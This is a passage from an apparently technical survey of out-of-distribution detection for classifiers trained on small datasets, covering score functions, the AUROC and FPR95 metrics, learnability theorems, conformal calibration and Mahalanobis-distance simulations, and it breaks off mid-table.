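# Out-of-distribution detection from small training sets and its effect on downstream systems

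## How a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine learning task of deciding whether a new input resembles a trained model's training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of K classes. A classifier always outputs one of the K classes because its builders assume that no other classes will appear in use. *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, a bank's research institute, calls this the closed-world assumption. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the assumption fails, where a classifier of dogs and cats receives a picture of a fox. The classifier can only label the fox a dog or a cat, so a detector adds a third possible answer, "none of the above".

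An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it belongs to one of the training classes, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it doesn't. The detector computes an OOD score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. In the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, the detector flags x when S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. A miss is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, such as a fox that is then classified as a dog, and a false alarm is a familiar input that it flags. Many papers reverse the score so that high values mean "familiar", but in the formulas below, a higher score always means a less familiar input.

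A dog in a raincoat against a dark background looks unlike the dogs in most training photographs, but the correct label is still "dog". Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift, and they call the appearance of a new class semantic shift. Most OOD benchmarks test only for new classes. Zhang and colleagues, who found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of inputs and labels where the training distribution has almost none. Under this definition, a fox that looks exactly like a dog is OOD, since no training example pairs that picture with the label "fox". But a detector couldn't identify it as OOD, because a detector receives only the picture and not the label.

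Out-of-distribution detection is easy to confuse with some neighbouring tasks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish it from selective classification, where a model abstains on hard inputs from its own classes, and from anomaly detection, which usually starts from normal examples without class labels. Open-set recognition is much closer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, regard it and out-of-distribution detection as the same problem under different test protocols.

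### Held-out classes, near and far

Testing a detector requires inputs that are known to be unfamiliar, and the simplest source is the dataset itself. Researchers train the classifier on some of the classes and hold out the rest as unfamiliar test inputs. Yang and colleagues split the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into six known and four held-out classes, and do the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For Tiny ImageNet, they use 20 classes as known and hold out 180. Known and held-out pictures come from the same source, so a detector cannot succeed by picking up on a difference in camera or background. Zhang and colleagues point out that this setup also makes the problem smaller and less realistic.

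The alternative is to take the unfamiliar inputs from a second dataset, and the difficulty then depends heavily on which dataset is used. Near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far OOD inputs plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 (other everyday objects in the same style) as near, and house numbers and surface textures as far. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. A detector that correctly accepted those pictures would otherwise have been penalized.

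The boundary between near and far OOD is not sharp. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are too many and too diverse for an obvious dividing line, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how badly detectors did on them. In their grouping, "near" therefore partly means "hard to detect". They class iNaturalist's wildlife photographs as far OOD, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) classes them as near OOD. Some inputs are even closer to the training data than near OOD. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes these as "adjacent" OOD, such as the same face with an expression that the training classes lack.

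### AUROC, FPR95 and a clash of conventions

Suppose a detector gives ten test inputs the scores 1 to 10. The five familiar inputs get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The five unfamiliar ones get 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher score than a random familiar one. Five unfamiliar and five familiar inputs make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar inputs at 9 and 10 score higher than all five familiar ones, and those at 5, 6 and 7 score higher than four each, so 22 pairs are in the right order. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

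FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Accepting four of the five familiar inputs gives only 80%, so the threshold has to sit just above 8 to accept all five. That threshold also accepts the unfamiliar inputs at 5, 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. Without the familiar input that scored 8, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be zero. FPR95 figures from small test sets therefore depend on a handful of odd-looking familiar inputs.

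FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate", and papers differ in which inputs they count as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count familiar inputs as positive, which gives FPR95 the meaning used above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts unfamiliar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On the toy list, catching all five unfamiliar inputs takes a threshold of 5, which also flags one of the five familiar inputs, the one at 8. FPR95 is then 20%, compared with 60% under the first definition for the same ten scores.

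Comparing FPR95 figures from different papers requires checking how each paper defines the metric. The OpenOOD benchmark treated familiar inputs as positive in its 2022 version and unfamiliar inputs as positive in its 2023 version. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, also treat unfamiliar inputs as positive. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, report the share of familiar inputs flagged at 95% detection, which they call FNR@95, and warn that others call it FPR@95. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, report the share of unfamiliar inputs caught when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, which equals 100% minus FPR95 when familiar inputs are positive.

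AUROC stays the same if the positive class is swapped and the scores are reversed, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) show in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It also needs no threshold, because it measures only how well the detector ranks inputs, and it doesn't depend on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. This makes it convenient for comparing methods but less so for predicting what happens in use, where someone has to pick a threshold and the proportion matters. For example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and a detector has an FPR95 of 60%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it flags 495 familiar inputs and 40 unfamiliar ones, so about one flag in thirteen is right.

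### Scores from the classifier's outputs

A neural classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit, written zᵢ for class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three of the five standard scores use only the logits. The other two use the features h(x), which are the values in the layer just before the logits.

| Score | Formula (higher = more suspicious) | Extra quantities from familiar examples |
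|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −maxᵢ pᵢ | none |
| Softmax entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ | none |
| Maximum logit | −maxᵢ zᵢ | none |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μᵢ) | class means μᵢ, covariance matrix S |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, with u = h/‖h‖ | stored features of the training examples |

Maximum softmax probability is the usual baseline. A classifier should give a lower top probability to an input whose class was absent from its training data. Softmax entropy is a variation that uses all the class probabilities, and it increases as the probability is spread more evenly across classes.

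Softmax probability can be as high for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and horses gives a photograph of a dog the logits 9, 4 and 3, and a photograph of a fox the logits 3, −2 and −3. The fox's logits are each 6 lower, so the differences are the same, and both photographs get a softmax probability for "dog" of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), or 99.1%. The fox has much weaker support for "dog" than the real dog has, but its support for "cat" and "horse" is weaker still, and the probabilities have to add up to one. Entropy is also the same for both photographs, since it is calculated from the same probabilities. The maximum logit does distinguish them, because it is 9 for the dog and 3 for the fox.

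In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show a CIFAR-10 classifier that gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. They propose the energy score, −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. The familiar photograph scored −11.19 and the house number −7.11.

Softmax can also make a familiar input look unfamiliar. If two classes look alike, an input that plainly belongs to one of them might get logits of 9, 8.9 and 2, which give a top probability of only 52%. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is why the baseline does poorly with hundreds of similar classes. On a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, replacing maximum softmax probability with maximum logit raised the average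 AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes look fairly distinct, the gain was 0.14 percentage points.

The softmax score can still help separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when confidence is high on the unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC for separating the noise from real digits was 90% because most digits scored even higher. The ranking depends on the gap between the two sets of scores, which narrows as the unfamiliar inputs become more like the familiar ones. For their part-of-speech tagger, trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% for separating newspaper words from tweets but only 61% for separating them from weblogs, which are closer to newspapers in style. In tests on newsgroup posts, with 15 topics known and 5 held out, it was 75%.

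### Scores from distances

Distance-based detectors treat an input as familiar if its features lie near those of some training examples, rather than relying only on the classifier's output. Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector μᵢ of each class over its Nᵢ training examples, then estimate one covariance matrix S from how all N training examples scatter around their own class averages. The Mahalanobis distance from a new input to a class average gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little. A separate covariance matrix for each class would be more flexible, but *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) uses one shared matrix because single classes tend to have too few examples to estimate their own.

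Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption on their networks' features and rejected it, so they scale every feature vector to length one and use the distance to the k-th nearest training example instead. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, their method had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did far better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and far worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

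Tajwar and colleagues built two two-dimensional toy datasets to show why no single score works best in every case. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar data and the line between the two known classes. A linear classifier is more confident the farther a point lies from that line, so maximum softmax probability ranked every unfamiliar point as more familiar than the familiar ones, giving an AUROC of 0%. Distance to the nearest training point scored 100%. In the second dataset, the unfamiliar points lie close to the line, beside a few stray familiar examples. Maximum softmax probability scored 100% on this dataset, while distance to the nearest training point scored 32.5%.

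The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has the same unevenness on real pictures. These are AUROC figures in percent, for near and then far OOD, with the classifiers trained on the full datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images) | ImageNet-1K (1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
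| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, Mahalanobis distance detects near-OOD inputs barely better than chance, so a poor result from a small training set may not be caused by the set's size. Far-OOD inputs can also be harder to detect than near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability reached 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets.

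### Three places where sample size enters

A classifier trained on few examples tends to overfit, and Raina and Schmah note that it may then be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs too. This affects every score above, since the logits and features they use come from the classifier.

**Fitting the detector's statistics.** The three logit-based scores need no further fitting. Mahalanobis distance needs the class means and the covariance matrix. For the 512 features in the CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues, that matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and errors in them affect every distance. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the matrix, but k has to suit the number of stored examples. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If there were only five images for each of ten classes, the 50th nearest neighbour would be the most distant training image.

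Detectors usually set the threshold at a percentile of their scores on familiar examples. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sorts the nearest-neighbour distances of n reference examples from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at number n(1 − α), where α is the intended false-alarm rate. With α = 5% and a thousand examples, that is the 950th distance, with fifty above it. With twenty examples, it is the 19th, so the threshold depends on where a single distance falls, and the real false-alarm rate on new inputs can be some way from 5%, by a margin that depends on n. Keeping a separate calibration set leaves fewer examples for training. With five examples per class, setting one aside from each removes a fifth of the training data.

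If an experiment shrinks the data in one of these places and leaves the others at full size, its result applies only to that place. Studies that report only AUROC leave out the threshold. A detector may keep most of its AUROC on a small training set and still let through far more foxes than its builders planned, because they set its threshold from twenty pictures.

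## What can be guaranteed from a finite sample

A builder can use twenty familiar pictures to estimate how often a detector will raise false alarms, because new familiar inputs come from the same source. Estimating how often it will miss unfamiliar inputs also requires some knowledge of those inputs.

### When familiar examples are not enough

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that for some broad collections of problems, no algorithm can learn OOD detection from familiar examples alone, however many it gets. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorems from error rates to AUROC.

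A problem in their setting consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and the share π of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will meet in use. The algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and picks a detector h from a fixed family, such as all neural networks of a certain size. If R_in(h) is the detector's average loss on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its average loss on unfamiliar ones, the overall loss is

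R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h)

A collection of problems is learnable if some algorithm comes within ε(n) of the best detector in the family, on average over training sets of size n. The bound ε(n) must be the same for every problem in the collection and shrink to zero as n grows.

The training data contain no information about π, so the algorithm needs a detector that is close to optimal for every value of π at once. Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition from this. For every π,

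min R(h) = (1 − π) min R_in(h) + π min R_out(h)

The left side uses one detector for both tasks, while the right side allows a different detector for each. The two sides are equal only if a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on both tasks at once.

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose that "dog" is the only known class, and that 10% of dog photographs look exactly like 10% of fox photographs. A detector that accepts everything raises no false alarms, and one that flags everything has no misses, so both minimums on the right are zero. But any single detector must either accept or flag each ambiguous photograph. Accepting them all adds 0.1π to the error, and flagging them all adds 0.1(1 − π). Accepting is better if foxes are rare and flagging is better if they are common, but a training set that contains only dogs gives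 no information about how common foxes are, however large it is.

If the collection includes every possible pair of distributions, some pairs overlap like this. No algorithm can then learn out-of-distribution detection across the whole collection if its family of detectors can divide inputs in more than one way.

OOD detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of points that its members can split into two groups in every possible way. Ordinary classification is normally learnable when this dimension is finite, as it is for typical neural networks. But Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is unlearnable over the set of all non-overlapping problems if the family of detectors has finite VC dimension, some detector in it accepts infinitely many inputs, and for every input there is a detector in it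 that flags that input.

Using AUROC, which needs no threshold, doesn't remove the difficulty, because the best ranking depends on which animals appear. It ranks fox-like dogs as the most anomalous dogs if foxes appear, but wolf-like dogs if wolves appear. The training set doesn't show which to expect.

### Assumptions that restore learnability

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, OOD detection is learnable with large enough fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector that memorizes its training examples and flags everything else shows why finiteness helps. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the training set grows to include nearly every input likely to occur. Digital pictures technically satisfy the condition, but a 32 × 32 colour picture with 256 levels per channel has about 10^7398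 possible values. No training set will ever cover a noticeable fraction of them, so the theorem is of little practical use for pictures.

Other conditions that Fang and colleagues give are closer to practice:

- If there is a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is one way to define far OOD, and the feature space is compact (closed and bounded), nearest-neighbour detection converges to the right answer, provided that the known classes are themselves learnable.
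- If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the family is "compatible". This means that for each familiar distribution, one detector is nearly the best on familiar inputs and also nearly the best on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.
- If some detector in the family makes no errors at all, detection is learnable under limits on the size of the family and on how unevenly the inputs are spread.

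In the last two cases, the excess loss shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. But all three conditions partly concern the unfamiliar inputs, so familiar examples are not enough to confirm them. In near-OOD detection, the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may well overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open when such detection is feasible.

These theorems give negative results partly because they require one rate ε(n) for every problem in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish this uniform learnability from a non-uniform kind, where the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. Under the non-uniform definition, several of the negative results become positive, and they supply algorithms and sample sizes for the learnable cases. These results are less useful to someone with only twenty examples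 than to someone who can keep collecting data, because there is no general way to know whether twenty are enough in a given case.

### Recovering the unknown class by subtraction

Misses become measurable if the builder has a second sample that contains some unfamiliar items, even without labels. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, have in mind a survey of freshwater insects. Scientists have a clean sample of the species they know and an unlabelled sample from a stream, and they can estimate what share π of the stream insects belongs to other species. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning a guarantee that holds up to a small error with high probability.)

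The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a detector on the clean sample and compute scores for both samples.
2. For each candidate threshold t, find F₀(t), the share of clean items that score t or less, and Fₘ(t), the same share for the mixed sample.
3. Estimate the share of unfamiliar items that score t or less: Fᵤ(t) = [Fₘ(t) − (1 − π) F₀(t)] / π.
4. Choose the highest t for which Fᵤ(t) is at most q, the tolerated share of misses, and flag everything that scores above it.

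Suppose the mixed sample has 1,000 insects, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and 875 of the 1,000 score 5 or less. In the clean sample, 95% score 5 or less, so the 900 familiar insects in the mixture should account for 855 of the 875. The other 20 must be unfamiliar. We can therefore estimate, without identifying any of the unfamiliar insects, that a threshold of 5 would miss about 20 of the 100.

The weak point is the division by π. If the count had been 885 instead of 875, a change of one percentage point, the estimated share of misses would have risen from 20% to 30%. Small errors in F₀ and Fₘ grow by a factor of up to (2 − π)/π, which is 19 when π is 10%. Since these errors shrink only as 1/√n, the factor enters the required sample size squared. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the detector misses at most a share q + ε of unfamiliar items if each sample has

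n > ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

With q = ε = δ = 0.05, the guarantee is that the detector catches at least 90% of unfamiliar items with 95% confidence. For each of the two samples, n is about 315,000 when the share of unfamiliar items is 10%, 1.33 million when it is 5%, and 34.6 million when it is 1%.

The bound is loose, and detection from small samples is much better in practice than it guarantees. In simulations with nine-dimensional data and a target of 98% detection, samples of 100 with a 10% share of unfamiliar items gave an average detection rate of 90.7%. The theorem would require samples of about 20,000 to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved in that setting. Detection was worse when unfamiliar items were rarer. With a 1% share, a mixed sample of 100 held about one unfamiliar item, and average detection was 71.0%. Increasing the sample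 size to 10,000 raised it only to 93.2%.

The guarantee on misses holds however good the detector is, but a worse detector raises more false alarms. On six standard benchmark datasets, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. An upper bound on π is enough if the detector generally gives unfamiliar items higher scores, but a loose bound can add many false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated π by at most one percentage point, detection improved by one to five points and false alarms rose by 1 to 33.6 points.

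The theorem also assumes that future unfamiliar insects come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample, so its guarantee does not cover a species that first arrives in the stream next year.

### Conformal p-values

A builder with only familiar examples can still control false alarms. The standard method is the conformal p-value, which measures how extreme a new score is compared with scores of familiar examples that played no part in training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic version:

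1. Split the familiar examples into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Fit the detector on the training set only, and then leave it unchanged.
3. Compute the scores of the n calibration examples.
4. For a new input, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as its own. Call the count c.
5. Compute p = (c + 1)/(n + 1), and flag the input if p ≤ α, the intended false-alarm rate.

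If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance that p ≤ α is at most α, whichever score is used. This requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that they could trade places without changing any probabilities.

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 18 examples that is 1/19, or about 5.3%, so a detector with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% would never flag an input, however unusual. For 19 examples it is exactly 5%, and the detector flags inputs that score higher than all 19. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples.

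The sorted-distance rule described earlier omits this correction when it puts the threshold at the 19th of twenty reference distances. A new familiar input has a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding the 19th distance, so the average false-alarm rate is 9.5%, not 5%. The conformal rule flags only inputs beyond the 20th distance.

Holding out 19 examples is a lot in a few-shot setting. With ten classes of five examples each, it leaves 31 of the 50 for training. The 5% rate then applies to familiar inputs as a whole. Controlling the rate for each class separately takes 19 held-out examples per class.

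The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have collected. Any particular set gives a false-alarm rate that is higher or lower. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, use a known result for how this realized rate varies. With 99 examples and α = 5%, it follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. There is a 44% chance that the realized rate is above 5%. The same formula gives these figures for other calibration sets, all with an intended and average rate of 5%:

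| Calibration examples | Smallest p-value | Standard deviation of realized rate | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 2.8 points | 5.7% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.7 points | below 0.01% |

Someone who will rely on a single calibration set for months may want a guarantee for that set. Reehorst and Schniter obtain one with a stricter cutoff on p. With 99 calibration examples, the ordinary rule flags an input if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as the input's score. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the detector may flag an input only if at most one is. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%, but the detector also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs.

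Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 calibration examples. If the detector flags only inputs that score above all 59, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 examples, the chance is 5.1%. The same minimum applies to testing a preset threshold on new in-distribution inputs. If its false-alarm rate were 5% or more, the probability of no alarms in 59 trials would be below 5%, so seeing none gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

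### How calibration goes wrong in small samples

Calibrating on the training examples avoids splitting the data, but it tends to set the threshold too low. This is because a detector tends to give its own training examples lower scores than new familiar inputs, especially if it has fitted a covariance matrix to few of them. Leave-one-out methods fit the detector repeatedly, each time without one example, and use the score of the missing example for calibration. Every example is then used for both fitting and calibration, but Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that the exact guarantee of the simple split no longer applies.

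An unfamiliar item that slips into the calibration set usually has the opposite effect and makes the test too cautious, as Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found on nine datasets in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. If one of 19 calibration pictures is an unnoticed fox with the highest score, the detector flags only inputs that score higher than the fox. Deleting every suspicious calibration example raises false alarms above the intended rate, because some of those examples are odd but genuine dogs. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check only the highest-scoring examples and remove the confirmed outliers, which is feasible for a small calibration set.

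Small calibration sets also cause a problem when a detector screens many inputs and the builder wants to limit the share of flags that are wrong. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the tolerated share, and flags those k inputs. For 1,000 inputs and a tolerated share of 10%, flagging fifty inputs requires p-values of 0.5% or less, which takes at least 199 calibration examples. With 19 examples, no p-value can be below 5%, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 500 of the 1,000 inputs score above every calibration example.

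### Certifying a threshold for a new category

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, study whether a builder with, say, four pictures of a new product could borrow calibration data from other products. They focus on factory inspection, where familiar inputs are pictures of flawless items and the detector looks for defects. The detector gets between one and eight flawless pictures of each category, or type of product.

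Thai and Nguyen first calibrated on the new product alone, using the leave-one-out method. The smallest possible p-value is 20% with four pictures and 11.1% with eight, so the detector never raised an alarm at intended rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At an intended rate of 20% with four pictures, it raised alarms, but not at that rate. On MVTec, which has 15 product categories, it flagged 34.1% of pictures of flawless products after random noise was added to the test pictures, and 33.6% after JPEG compression. The calibration pictures were clean, so they were not exchangeable with the test pictures. On VisA, which has 12 other categories, the rate stayed between 13.3% and 14.6% under the same kinds of corruption.

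A high AUROC did not protect against this. A nearly identical detector with four pictures per product had an AUROC of 93.7% on clean MVTec images.

Adding pictures of other products makes the calibration set larger, but the strength of the evidence about a new product depends on the number of product categories in the set. A thousand pictures of bottles and cables are good evidence about false alarms on bottles and cables, but they count as only two observations about false alarms on a new product.

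Thai and Nguyen calculate how many categories a certificate would need if the threshold caused no false alarms in any of them. The argument is the one that gave 59 above, with categories in place of pictures. If the average false-alarm rate over new categories were α, a sample of n categories could still be free of alarms with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, in the worst case where alarms are concentrated in a few categories. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 5%, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α):

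| Certified false-alarm rate | Fewest categories, at 95% confidence | With Thai and Nguyen's own bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 60 |
| 10% | 29 | 240 |
| 5% | 59 | 958 |

The middle column gives minimums, and meeting them doesn't guarantee success. The right-hand column is much higher because the procedure behind it uses a looser bound (Hoeffding's inequality) and allows for several simultaneous claims. Its values are for a single candidate threshold, and more candidates would raise them further.

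Real benchmarks have far too few categories. The procedure needs separate categories for setting the scale of the scores, proposing thresholds and certifying them, which left only three or four for certification. In all 960 configurations that Thai and Nguyen tried, it certified no threshold and defaulted to one that never raises an alarm. These failures share one cause, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Dividing the categories differently would have left at most 13 for certification, but even a 20% rate requires at least 14.

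When Thai and Nguyen counted pictures instead, they had 72 to 191 units per test and obtained usable thresholds in 36.7% to 60.3% of cases, depending on the datasets. Those certificates apply to new pictures from the same mixture of products.

The minimum counts hold only for methods that make no assumption about how false-alarm rates vary between categories. A method that uses a statistical model of that variation could need fewer, if the model is right. The certificate also covers only the average over new categories, so results for a particular product may be much worse. It also assumes that the categories are a random sample of all those that might arise, which is doubtful for 15 products chosen for a benchmark.

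### The same false-alarm rate with very different misses

Conformal calibration bounds how often a detector flags familiar inputs, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. For example, a detector that scores every input at random can be calibrated to flag 5% of familiar inputs. It then flags 5% of unfamiliar inputs too and misses the other 95%.

More recent methods try to raise the detection rate when calibration data are scarce. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled test inputs to improve the score, but its p-values still cannot go below 1/(n + 1), and its guarantees still concern false alarms and the share of flags that are wrong.

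Detectors with the same false-alarm rate can miss very different shares of unfamiliar pictures. Reehorst and Schniter compared several detectors trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, with each threshold set to flag 5% of familiar test pictures. Their best combination of scores caught 99.3% of house numbers but only 54.3% of pictures from CIFAR-100, whose objects are closer to the known classes. Maximum softmax probability caught 74.9% and 32.6% of the same two sets. Mahalanobis distance caught 11.7% of the house numbers and 4.3% of pictures from ImageNet, where random scores would have caught about 5%.

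## Simulations of distance-based detectors fitted to too few examples

A simulation can vary how many examples are used to estimate a detector's class means and covariance matrix while keeping the features fixed. Any change in detection then comes from those estimates and not from a worse classifier.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew n training points and n test points from one Gaussian distribution with d independent features of variance 1. They fitted a mean and a covariance matrix to the training points and measured how far the points in both sets lay from the fit. At d = 2,000, about the number of features in the image network ResNet-101, the test points lay much farther away than the training points, even though both sets came from the same distribution.

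### Why new familiar points look far away

Let m and S be the mean and covariance matrix fitted to the n training points. The squared distance of a point x is (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m). With the true mean and covariance, it would be the sum of the squares of d standard normal variables, which averages d.

The training points also average d, whatever their number:

(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − m) = tr(S⁻¹S) = d

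Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is exact because S measures the scatter of these same points.

A new point had no influence on S. Its deviation x − m has a variance of 1 + 1/n in every direction, where the 1/n comes from the error in m. The matrix nS follows a Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and a standard result for that distribution gives the average inverse as E[S⁻¹] = n/(n − d − 2) · I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the two and adding up over d directions gives

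E[squared distance] = d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2) ≈ d · n/(n − d)

The formula holds for any Gaussian, whether or not its features are correlated, because stretching or rotating all the points together leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged. The formula requires n to be larger than d + 2. If n is d or less, S has no inverse.

The inflation comes mainly from inverting S. S is nearly right on average, but it overestimates the variance in some directions and underestimates it in others. Suppose the true variance is 1 everywhere, and S estimates it as 0.5 in half of the directions and 1.5 in the other half. The average estimate is still 1, but the average of the reciprocals is (2 + 0.67)/2, or 1.33, so squared distances are a third too large on average. With the same true variance and 5,000 points in 2,000 dimensions, the estimates range from about 0.14 to 2.7.

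For d = 2,000, the true distance of a typical point is √2000, or 44.7. The formula gives an average squared distance of 3,336 for n = 5,000 and 2,223 for n = 20,000, or distances of 57.8 and 47.1. Maciejewski and colleagues concluded from their simulated distributions that unfamiliar points would be detectable only beyond distances of about 62 and 50. These cutoffs are higher than the averages because the distances of familiar points vary, with standard deviations of about 1.2 and 0.8. Both cutoffs are roughly 3.6 standard deviations above the average, near the upper end of the range for familiar points.

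### How the inflation turns into misses

Setting the threshold to accept 95% of the training points puts it at about 46 for either sample size. With 5,000 training points, the detector then flags practically every new input from the training distribution. Even with 20,000, it flags about 95% of them.

A separate calibration set corrects the threshold, but unfamiliar points move outwards too. The gap between the average squared distances of familiar and unfamiliar points grows by the same factor, n/(n − d), so a simple rescaling would leave the ranking intact. But the random spread of the squared distances grows by that factor to the power 1.5. Measured against the spread, the gap therefore shrinks by a factor of

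√(1 − d/n)

which is 0.95 for n = 20,000, 0.77 for n = 5,000, and close to zero when n is barely larger than d.

The table shows how this affects an unknown class with the same spread as the familiar one and a centre 16 units away, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single feature. The figures are approximations from the same Gaussian model, with d = 2,000.

| Points used to fit S | Typical distance of a new familiar point | Threshold that accepts 95% of familiar points | Unknowns accepted |
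|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance known | 44.7 | 45.9 | 1.5% |
| 20,000 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 2.4% |
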